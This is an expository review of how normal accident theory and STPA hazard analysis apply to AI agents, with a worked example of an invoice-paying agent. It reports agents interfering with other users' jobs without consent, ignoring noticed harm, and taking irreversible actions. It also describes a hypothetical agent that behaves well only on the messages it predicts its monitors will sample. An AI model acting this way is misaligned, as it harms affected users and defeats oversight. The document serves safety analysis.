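Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders in a group often fail to help. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams tended to do all three less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for these behaviours. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because the model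 reading the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to quote a passage to support every label. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Adding reviewers for each module did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead restored testing and repair, while the specification seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own modules.

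This resembles a normal accident in that agents could stay within their assignments and still produce a dangerous program. Unlike in a normal accident, any agent that ran the finished program could see the harm, and there was enough slack to run it. Some teams noticed the harm and did nothing about it. Kroll and colleagues argue that in most famous disasters, people likewise knew of the hazard, but their organisations gave them reasons not to act. Perrow's own list of preventable disasters supports that view, so the theory of normal accidents may explain fewer AI failures than its name suggests.

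### Agents that serve different people

The coders had a common task, but the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different user and had to share a scarce resource. The paper compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that served every user, in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Scores are the value of completed work as a share of the highest possible value.

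| Model | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages | Team that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger teams did less, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved teams of every size.

In a second setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, which meant moving routine appointments. Some patients' details arrived over several calls. For 70% of these patients, Opus 5 teams booked the visit in time and found a new slot for the person displaced, compared with 85% for the coordinator. In 57% of the cases that the teams missed, the agent handling the patient already had every relevant fact, so missing information was not the main reason for the failures. Opus 5 teams did better without direct messaging,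 at 81% compared with 70% over the comparable runs. With firmer instructions, including a rule against offering an alternative to a same-day visit, the messaging teams reached 95% and overtook the coordinator.

A third setting comes closest to what Perrow meant by tight coupling. Agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. The request reached the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed runs, but that agent had read it before committing in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran episodes that had failed. When they simply repeated the episodes with Opus 5, the agents honoured the request 46% of the time. Letting only a lead agent check out made little difference, at 47%. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages, which created slack at the one step the agents could not undo, raised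 the figure to 73%.

Agents can also be coupled without exchanging messages. A shared model can act as a common cause, and Perrow counts such *common-mode connections* among the signs of complexity. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents given the same traffic forecast reacted the same way, even when their personal histories differed. Journeys averaged under 60 minutes for 129 of the 240 human participants and for none of the agents.

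*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect more cleanly. Groups of nine agents chose between two services and could complete eight jobs if at least six chose the first and at least two the second. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate whether all nine received the same number or each received a different one. But the group did markedly worse when all nine received the same number, because they then tended to choose the same service. Maas recommends using a variety of AI designs to prevent cascades, but here giving different inputs to agents running the same model was enough to reduce the loss.

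### Whether anyone can measure the axes

Perrow's chart can help predict accidents only if analysts can place a system on it before one happens. Williams and Yampolskiy use broad categories for coupling because finer ones would probably be arbitrary. They call the difference between linear and complex interactions "ultimately subjective", since a process that baffles a beginner may be simple to an experienced operator. Perrow cites a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in chemical plants and supported the theory, but nobody has done the equivalent for AI.

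Researchers who study *high reliability organisations*, which run hazardous operations with few accidents, used air traffic control as evidence that good organisation can keep complex, tightly coupled systems safe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that air traffic control is neither complex nor tightly coupled, because controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the airspace into sectors with limited contact between them. Perrow lists air transport among the complex and tightly coupled systems but also says that separation rules loosened its coupling. If analysts can reclassify a system as less complex or less tightly coupled after seeing its good safety record, no record could count against Perrow's theory.

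### Whether more safety means more complexity

Dulac and colleagues accept that Perrow identified two real sources of danger, but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They say he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and they agree that it can be dangerous. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. They don't have to foresee every combination of events, because some protections, such as lifeboats on a ship, are useful whatever causes the accident.

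In Leveson's control-based model, STAMP, engineers first identify which states of the whole system are dangerous and then design controls to prevent them, so each control has a more specific purpose than adding another layer of protection. A permission system that blocks every deletion on a live database is one such control. It adds a part to the system but removes many of the combinations of events that an analyst would otherwise have to consider.

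The criticism is somewhat unfair to Perrow, who also recommended decoupling and simpler designs. The remaining dispute is over how much usefulness people would have to give up. The agent experiments support Dulac and colleagues on the narrower point that a well-chosen control need not make things worse. Extra reviewers did little, but a lead with authority over the whole program and a block on premature checkout both helped. However, the experimenters knew which failure they were trying to prevent, so their results cannot refute Perrow's claim, which is about combinations that nobody has foreseen.

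Perrow found one reason for optimism in the year 2000 date change, when many people feared that computers would fail together. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. However, extensive repairs beforehand and close attention on the day helped, and companies that connect AI agents to each other may have neither.

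### Purposes and new functions

In Perrow's purest case of a system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong. The theory therefore does not account for the users who manipulated Tay, or for parts that pursue conflicting aims. In the shared-budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. These runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference, so an analyst who looked only at the total score would have missed the interference. Loosening the coupling might limit what one agent can do to another's work, but it would not remove the conflict between their users.

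The chart also depends on a technology keeping the same functions long enough for someone to place it. Engineers can move a nuclear plant to another part of the chart by redesigning it, but it will still produce electricity. A general-purpose model can draft letters in the morning and control a company's payments in the afternoon, after one employee connects it to a new tool. Bianchi and colleagues recommend a confirmation screen to loosen the coupling between a language model and a self-driving car, but someone has to know that the model will be driving before they can add one.

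## How systems-theoretic hazard analysis works, with an AI payment agent as the example

This kind of confirmation screen limits what one part of a system can do to another. Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) defines safety entirely in terms of such limits. An analyst begins with *safety constraints*, which are rules that the whole system must obey, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A loss occurs when nothing in the system enforces one of these constraints.

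Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Software was meant to shut the engines down when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. Engineers knew that this type of sensor gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention it. Programmers had made the software start early to spread out the processor's workload, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It registered the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, software and engines all worked as specified, but nothing enforced the constraint that the engines must run until the lander is on the ground.

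### The control loop

In STAMP, a *controller* sends *control actions* to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* about its state. The controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It chooses its actions by applying a decision rule, the *control algorithm*, to its representation of the process's state, the *process model*. On the lander, the process model changed to "landed" too early, and the control algorithm then shut down the engines, as it was supposed to do after a landing.

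People have process models too. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed so softly in a crosswind in Moscow that its switches did not register weight on the wheels, and the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it hit an embankment.

Most systems have many loops, which analysts arrange in a *control structure*, a hierarchy with commands running down and feedback running up. A downward line between two boxes means only that the upper one can send commands to the lower one. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that the lower one will obey or send accurate feedback.

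### Losses, hazards and constraints

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. It has four steps, illustrated here with an invented example. A small firm that sells kitchen equipment uses an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices and release payments through the bank. The agent handles up to 40 invoices a day. A bookkeeper sets the largest payment it may release, currently £2,000, and reads a log of the previous day's payments at nine each morning.

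In the first step, the owner and the bookkeeper decide which losses they want to prevent.

- L-1: The firm loses money that it cannot recover.
- L-2: A supplier that the firm depends on stops delivering.

The analyst then looks for states of the system that could lead to these losses.

- H-1: The firm has paid money that it does not owe. [L-1]
- H-2: A valid invoice is still unpaid after its due date. [L-2]

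Both hazards leave out the agent because "the agent misreads an invoice" is only one possible cause of H-1, and listing it here could distract the analyst from others. "Money leaves the account" would be too broad, because the firm has to pay its suppliers. In STPA, the analyst assumes the worst case, in which the supplier keeps any overpayment and won't wait for a late payment.

Turning the hazards round gives the constraints. The analyst also adds one for limiting the damage if H-1 occurs anyway.

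- SC-1: The firm must pay only what it owes. [H-1]
- SC-2: The firm must pay every valid invoice by its due date. [H-2]
- SC-3: If the firm pays money that it does not owe, someone must notice while it can still recover the money. [H-1]

### The control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure, which has two loops here.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
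|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Agent | Set the payment limit; suspend the agent | Log of the previous day's payments, at 9 a.m. |
| Agent | Bank account | Release payment | Balance and payment confirmations from the bank |

The agent is in both rows because the bookkeeper controls the agent and the agent controls the account. Invoices are an outside input rather than a command or feedback, although someone could write one to manipulate the agent. The table already shows a weakness, because the bookkeeper can suspend the agent at any time but finds out only once a day whether there is a reason to.

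### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action would lead to a hazard. An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong length of time. These are the results for "release payment".

| Kind | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-1: The agent does not release payment for a valid invoice that is due today. [H-2] |
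| Given | UCA-2: The agent releases payment for an invoice that the firm has already paid. [H-1] |
| Given | UCA-3: The agent releases more than the firm owes on an invoice. [H-1] |
| Mistimed | UCA-4: The agent releases payment before the goods arrive, although the firm owes it only on delivery. [H-1] |
| Kept up for the wrong length of time | Does not apply |

The last kind does not apply because a single payment has no duration. It would apply if the agent could set up standing orders, since an order might continue after a contract ends.

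Each entry describes the actual situation, and the next step covers how the agent represents it. UCA-3 stays in the table despite the £2,000 limit. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to record unsafe control actions even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not be enough.

### Two loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe control action to explain how it could happen. These explanations are called *loss scenarios*, and each should lead to a design requirement.

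One scenario for UCA-3 involves delayed feedback. At half past nine on Monday, just after the bookkeeper has read the log, a supplier starts using a new invoice layout. It shows the customer's running total for the year above the amount due, and the agent pays the running total. The supplier sends 15 invoices that day. The agent overpays them by an average of £600 each, but no payment exceeds £2,000. The bookkeeper would have suspended the agent after seeing the first overpayment, but doesn't read the log again until Tuesday morning, when the firm has already overpaid by £9,000.

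The worst case is far higher. Forty payments of £2,000 come to £80,000 between one reading of the log and the next, so a limit on each payment does little to cap the total. The analyst therefore writes a requirement that links the two:

- R-1: The payment software must hold all further payments once the agent has released £5,000 since the bookkeeper last approved the log.

The right figure depends on how much the firm can afford to lose. R-1 also makes H-2 more likely, because valid invoices will go unpaid if the bookkeeper is ill for a week. The analyst has to repeat the steps with the new rule, and may decide that the firm needs a deputy who can approve the log. Larger firms can have the same kind of delay. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe staff at an AI company shutting down a coding agent too late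 because a warning or a decision was delayed.

UCA-2 can result from a wrong process model. The firm paid invoice 2217 two weeks ago, but the supplier's records are out of date and it sends a reminder numbered 2217-R. The agent treats this as a new invoice and pays it. The bank confirmed the first payment correctly and on time. Perhaps that confirmation is not in the prompt for the new task, or perhaps it is there and the model does not connect the two numbers. The requirement should work in both cases:

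- R-2: Before each payment, the payment software must add up what the firm has already paid against the same purchase order, and hold the payment if the new total would exceed the value of the order.

An ordinary program can do this from the firm's ledger, without any information about how the agent interpreted the reminder. But it needs the right order number, and if the agent supplies that number, the analyst has another scenario to investigate.

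The bookkeeper's process model of the agent can also be wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario in which a human controller overestimates what an AI system can do. A bookkeeper who wrongly assumes that the agent checks every invoice against an order may read the log less carefully.

### A control algorithm that nobody wrote

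STPA has produced two useful requirements, but the analyst had to invent the new invoice layout and the reminder. With conventional software, the analyst can derive more of the scenarios from the design. Leveson and Thomas describe an automatic brake controller on an aircraft. Its wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working, so the controller registers a stop while the aircraft is still rolling. An engineer can find this problem by comparing the controller's rule with the sensor's behaviour.

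The payment agent has no such rule to examine. The firm can put "never pay an invoice twice" in the prompt, but the prompt is an input to the model, and training determined how the model responds to it. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *RL-STPA* with a drone controller trained by trial and error. They searched for loss scenarios by experiment, for example by adding wind and sensor noise, and they acknowledge that this method cannot provide formal guarantees.

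Nobody wrote the bookkeeper's control algorithm either, but STPA still covers people. Leveson and Thomas include them in the same diagrams as machines and treat their decisions as the product of training, procedures and experience. This explains why the analyst could get as far as R-1 and R-2. However, analysts know a great deal about how tired or hurried people make mistakes but less about language models, and what they learn from one version of a model may not apply to the next.

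### A process model that nobody can read

The process model normally helps engineers decide what feedback a controller needs. For example, the brake controller has to register when the aircraft has landed, so engineers give it a signal that shows whether there is weight on the wheels. They can also inspect the program to see where it stores this information.

Part of the payment agent's process model is easy to find, because the bookkeeper can read the whole prompt, including any list of paid invoices. But whether the agent treats 2217-R as a duplicate of 2217 depends on the language model's weights. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes an agent as having a "belief state" that it updates on each pass through its loop. This describes what the agent does reasonably well, but gives an analyst nothing to inspect. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*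 (2026) points out that an agent's internal state consists of a frozen model and an opaque context, with no structured set of beliefs.

Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model as the understanding it gained in training. For a payment agent, that includes what an invoice is but not which invoices this firm has paid, which the agent has to learn from its prompt. The analyst therefore has to consider both the weights and the prompt, and the interaction between them is the hardest part to check.

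This also weakens the obvious safeguard of telling the agent to ask the bookkeeper whenever it is unsure. That instruction works only if the agent can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports experiments in which agents took irreversible actions that affected users without recognising that they had exceeded their competence. R-2 is more dependable because it uses the ledger to establish what the firm has paid.

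### An action list that may be incomplete

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete. This completeness applies to each control action on the analyst's list, but does not guarantee that the list includes every action. Automation does not remove this limit. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses a language model to help with STPA and applies the four kinds to each control action, so it does not analyze any action missing from the list.

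Engineers can list an aircraft's control actions by inspecting its design, but an AI agent's list depends on its tools, and one tool can allow many actions. If the firm's email connection can send messages as well as read them, the agent might accept a supplier's new prices and commit the firm to paying them, which an analysis that lists only "release payment" would miss.

The problem gets much worse if someone adds a code interpreter so that the agent can check sums, because the agent can then run any program it writes. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no general method can predict whether such an agent will do something dangerous. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program p on an input x and then, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. Therefore

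the agent is unsafe on x if and only if p halts on x.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program will halt. An algorithm that could always predict the agent's safety would solve that problem, so it cannot exist. A list of approved tools does not help if it includes an interpreter, because the agent can still pass a program to the interpreter as data.

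Real agents have time limits and finite memory. Franco and Gershenson show that under suitable limits the question becomes decidable but remains intractable in general. They also prove that no automatic guard can block every program that behaves like q without also blocking some harmless ones.

A safe payment agent is still possible. The firm can accept a guard that blocks too much, or do without the interpreter. It can also arrange for the bank to accept payments only through the software that enforces R-1 and R-2. That software only checks the resulting payment request, so it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. The proof is a strong argument for giving the agent few tools, each with a narrow purpose.

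### From hazards to rules for tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also places the checks outside the agent. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using tools to list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though no tool has failed and nobody has attacked the system.

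Their version of STPA begins with the people the agent affects and what they value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value prompt notice, so late notice is also a loss. The researchers turn these losses into requirements and then into rules that software can check. "Do not include private information" becomes a rule that treats all details of an event as private from anyone not attending it, so no model has to judge whether a particular title is sensitive. "Notify attendees promptly" becomes a rule that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change.

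They sort the rules into four groups, which would also suit the invented payment agent.

| Group | Calendar agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | Private data going into an email | A payment that takes an order above its value |
| Always require | An email to each attendee after a change | A ledger entry after each payment |
| Allow without asking | The first such email to each attendee | A payment under £200 to an existing supplier |
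| Ask the user | Including private information in an email | The first payment to a new bank account |

The rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest one cautious option, blocking all emails after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent probably has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, so this could also block the notifications that another rule requires.

To apply the rules, the software needs information about each tool and its data. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which such descriptions are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues propose mandatory labels for what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. The software could then keep private data from any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when a label is "unsure".

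The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the attendees under the rules. This is good evidence that the rules allow useful work, but the test used a formal model of the tools, not a working agent, and the result depends on correct labels. The researchers had not yet built the software to intercept real tool calls.

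The rules apply to tool calls, so they work even though nobody can read the agent's control algorithm or process model. However, they depend more on the list of tools, and giving the agent a code interpreter would cause the difficulty that Franco and Gershenson describe.

Doshi and colleagues also leave out the control structure and the four kinds of unsafe control action. Their method would probably find the duplicate payment, since a rule about payments can prevent it. It could easily miss the danger of a daily log, because that danger comes from how the bookkeeper supervises the agent. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, keeps both but describes STPA as labour-intensive and requiring experts. A small firm might reasonably choose the shorter method, but it would then have to examine the supervision separately.

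The paper covers only agents with a specific task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent with a wide scope. The payment agent is therefore a favourable case for this kind of analysis.

*Sapien* (2026) offers a way to write rules for more varied work. Before each task, a language model reads the user's request and the tool documentation and writes a policy for that task. Separate software then checks every tool call against the policy and returns any refusal to the agent, which can then try something else. This saves a person from writing rules for every task, but the safety constraints now come from a learned system too. If the model leaves a necessary restriction out of the policy, the software will allow the unsafe action even when it enforces the policy correctly.

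## What happened when analysts applied STPA to learned systems

Analysts applied STPA to systems with learned parts well before companies began deploying language-model agents. For *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Qi, Dong and colleagues searched for such work and selected 31 papers dating from 2015 to 2023. Self-driving vehicles were the most common subject, and others included ships, drones, robots and a smart television. In 17 of the papers, analysts modified STPA or combined it with another method, such as fault trees.

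Qi and colleagues found two gaps in the 31 papers. In 29 of them, analysts covered only the finished system in operation and left out how developers had collected the data and trained the model. In all 31, analysts treated each component, including the learned one, as a single box in the diagram.

### Keeping the neural network as a box

Treating a neural network as a black box can be sensible. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) did so in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, which analyzes a proposed test flight called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. Verifying such a controller by flight testing might take hundreds of billions of hours, so the design relies on a *run-time assurance* system, a guard of the kind that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It changes any command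 that would bring the two aircraft too close together or take the wingman outside its permitted area.

The program picks the command u that is closest to the network's own command, u_des, and still satisfies every safety condition:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every condition i

Here x is the state of the aircraft and each BC_i is a *barrier constraint*. A rule that only checks the present distance would not be enough, because an aircraft at the minimum distance may already be closing too fast to avoid a collision. Suppose the wingman is closing at 20 metres per second and can reduce that speed by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 2) = 100 metres to stop closing. Let h be the gap between the aircraft, minus the minimum gap, minus this stopping distance. The barrier constraint is then

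(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero when h is zero and grows with h. When the aircraft are far apart, the margin h can shrink quickly and the network flies as it likes. When h reaches zero, the program allows no command that would shrink it further.

Hobbs and colleagues analysed the system before it was built so that the results could become design requirements. They drew on a 2015 analysis of another test, Have Raider, in which conventional control software performed the same manoeuvre. Such reuse is possible because a collision is the same hazard whichever software causes it, and the analyst does not need to know how the network produced its command.

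The conditions were unusually favourable, however. The aircraft would fly by day, in clear weather and within a fixed range of altitudes, and the lead aircraft would follow a planned route. A safety pilot on board the wingman could take over at any time. Most importantly, instruments can measure both dangers the program guards against.

### Extending the loop into training

Qi and colleagues designed DeepSTPA, a version of STPA, to fill the two gaps they had found. It adds control loops for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model, and it divides the neural network into layers. They tried it on an automatic emergency braking system whose controller had learned by trial and error in simulation. In each situation, the controller estimates the future reward from each possible action, called the action's *Q-value*, and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

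The developers are also controllers in the training loops, and one of their unsafe control actions is designing an incomplete reward. If they forget a secondary goal, the software gets no reward for pursuing it and may later brake at the wrong time. An analysis of only the car on the road would show that the brakes did not engage, but its diagram would not include the person who designed the reward. The extra loops therefore improve the analysis, although they do not require a new theory. Kroll and colleagues say systems safety covers as much of a system's development and management as the analysis needs.

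Analyzing the network's layers was less useful. One entry in the list is that a filter in the network may be too large and miss detail in its input, which an engineer can at least check. Another is that the highest estimated Q-value differs from the true one. That is nearly what it means for this kind of controller to be wrong, so the entry restates the problem without explaining it. The proposed remedies include trying random actions during training and replaying past experience, but controllers of this type normally do both, and Qi and colleagues include both in their description of the training stage. Nothing in the list helps an engineer predict the traffic situation in which the brakes will fail.

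Larger models are even harder to divide into components. A research scientist interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) said that a model's main functions are often represented across the whole network, particularly in larger models. An analyst who treated each layer of a language model as a component would have trouble writing down what each one is supposed to do.

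Qi and colleagues also compared DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA. They rated ordinary STPA as finding hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as finding them "comprehensively", but they rated DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. They assigned these ratings themselves, and the ordinary STPA results came from an earlier paper about a different braking system, so the two analyses differed in system as well as method. DeepSTPA was bound to produce a longer list because its diagram has more control actions. It is unknown whether the extra entries would prevent more accidents.

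### Losses beyond injury and damage

Many people who work on AI risk worry less about crashes than about discrimination, lost privacy or damage to livelihoods. In a 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 practitioners at six companies whether STPA and FMEA could help them assess such harms. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it with the practitioner for about ten minutes.

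Many of the practitioners liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. They also valued having a fixed procedure, since their own assessments were often improvised. But they asked how either method would work for a language model with no defined application. One ethicist warned that control loops would represent social relationships poorly. A product manager thought both methods were so different from the company's engineering culture that it would need to hire a new type of person to use them. The practitioners also wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before exploring it further.

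These were first impressions from people with no training in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of the obstacles to adopting STPA than of its accuracy. In an earlier interview study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues concluded, more pessimistically, that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

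| System | Kind of model | Sources of information | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | A meeting with the developers and a published paper | Death or injury; loss of privacy; harm to a doctor's reputation |
| Automatic insulin dosing | Reinforcement learning | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | Death or injury; loss of comfort and autonomy |
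| Pictures for video storyboards | Text-to-image model | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | Loss of creativity; loss of diversity |

The sepsis system shows why an analysis should cover how a model is used as well as the model itself. An alert is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert works as a command and the same software becomes a controller in the diagram. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable and miss the danger that a doctor will trust an alert too much and misdiagnose a baby.

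The storyboard case partly answers the practitioners' question about models with no defined application. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague, because nobody could tell which hazards were controllable within it, so they analysed how an artist produces and publishes one storyboard. The artist chooses the prompt, filters screen the prompt and the picture, and someone decides whether to publish. An analyst can examine all of these decisions. However, the results apply only to storyboards, and using the same model to forge a photograph would require another analysis.

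PHASE needed little change to STPA's method of finding unsafe control actions. Its larger additions were a wider range of losses and a class of loss scenarios in which safeguards fail to keep up with retraining, updates or new uses. Rismani and colleagues call these scenarios unique to AI, which seems too strong, because accidents in older systems also happened when a process had changed and its controllers still had an outdated picture of it. Retraining is more unusual in that it can change a model's behaviour in ways that no engineer chose.

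An analyst using STPA can list "loss of creativity" as a loss, but naming the system state that leads to it, or getting people to agree that it has occurred, is harder. Kroll and colleagues ask whether translating social harms into the language of safety engineering would narrow people's view of them. In the 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues point out a more basic limit. STPA might make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but it could not settle whether anyone should automate that judgement.

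### Lists of AI-specific causes

Barrett and colleagues compiled a table of AI-related causes for each part of the control loop to help analysts think of loss scenarios. They demonstrated it on a fictional intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags possible bomb plots. The loss to be prevented is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. Staff check samples of both flagged and unflagged messages and can adjust the agent's settings.

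| Part of the loop | Possible cause | How it could happen at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's decision rule | They have become dependent on the AI | They keep using the agent's results even though it makes mistakes |
| Staff's process model | They do not realise how an update changed the AI | A new keyword unexpectedly makes the agent worse at detecting other threats |
| Commands to the AI | An update takes effect too late | Suspects adopt new code words while new settings await approval |
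| The process that contains the AI | The AI ranks its goals differently from its designers | The agent puts privacy first and does not flag a plot that would identify the people involved |
| Feedback to staff | The AI gives a misleading picture of its work | The agent predicts which messages staff will sample and complies only on those |

Some of these causes, such as the slow approval of new settings, would be familiar in any large organisation. The last two depend on what the particular model can do and tends to do, so the analyst needs evidence about it to judge how seriously to take them.

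Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to use. But the same team wrote both the table and the example, so their experience is weak evidence that the table would help anyone discover a cause they had not already considered. They also report that Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI system in 2025 and found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss.

Barrett and colleagues justify using STPA partly by comparing AI systems with people. People are also opaque and sometimes deceptive, yet analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of employees who together know far more than the executive does. Barrett and colleagues accept that the comparison has limits, since an AI system might act much faster than people and deceive on a much larger scale.

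The table covers only people supervising a process that contains an AI, and only while the system is in operation. It excludes groups of interacting agents, AI systems that modify their own training, malicious people, the layers of management above the supervisors, and AI systems acting as controllers. For the invented kitchen-equipment firm, the table would therefore help with the bookkeeper's supervision of the payment agent but not with the agent's control of the bank account. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach could work for systems much more capable than people.

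### Language models as analysts

Some researchers have tried to make STPA cheaper by giving part of the work to a language model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* used GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The analysis began with 20 groups of stakeholders, from users to local businesses, and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. GPT-4o could work through all the losses in a few minutes for under two dollars. It then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision.

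One of the 50 hazards the model listed was that the chatbot might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions. The researchers chose three others to pursue: poor personalisation, no central monitoring dashboard and no way for users to withdraw consent. They meant to illustrate a process, so the choice is not necessarily a mistake, but it shows how much still depends on people after the model produces its list. The missing dashboard is also not really a hazard in Leveson and Thomas's sense, because it is a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state of the system.

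The later steps were more useful. The researchers added a dashboard to the design and then used STPA to look for weaknesses in their own plan. They realised that nothing ensured an operator would check the dashboard, or keep checking it after too many false alarms, so they added automated alerts, a process for eliminating false ones and a monthly meeting with the operator. These are ordinary management measures, and a developer who thought only about the language model could easily have missed them.

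*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines what can go wrong when a language model carries out the analysis. A model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". It may also be unclear later which version of the model produced which result. The researchers applied STPA to their own tool to find such problems, then built in checks for them.

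For each kind of unsafe control action, the model must either write an entry or explain why that kind does not apply. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague language, unverified standards and missing statements of confidence. If they find errors, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the analysis unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the block. The tool also records the model version, the settings and a digital fingerprint of every prompt and response.

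Such checks are good at catching errors in form, but a precise, testable constraint could pass all of them and still be wrong. Someone who knows the system still has to review the content, and should probably start with the model's list of control actions.

The choice of model also affects the results. When the researchers had models analyse the tool itself, a pair of leading models recovered 18 of its 21 rules for writing an analysis and all eight of its rules for matters such as record-keeping and export. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the first kind and three of the second. On conventional systems, models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These counts are a poor guide to quality because a more finely divided control structure produces more entries.

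Running several models and comparing their answers may help, but two analyses can describe the same thing in different words. The tool originally compared items by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement even when two models had only given the same controllers different names. Comparing the words in each item worked better but still found far fewer matches than comparing their meaning, with a gap of 43 to 61 percentage points for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints. Agreement would not be conclusive either, because language models tend to share errors. A model that analyses an agent built on a similar model may miss the same situations that the agent handles badly.

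### Whether AI is really so different

Much of STPA carried over to learned systems, which gives some support to Kroll and colleagues' argument that AI is less novel than many safety researchers assume. Engineers encountered baffling behaviour long before machine learning. On one Space Shuttle mission, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules interpreted the same sensors differently. Kroll and colleagues say that unexpected behaviour in a complicated, poorly understood system does not show that the system has a fundamentally new capability.

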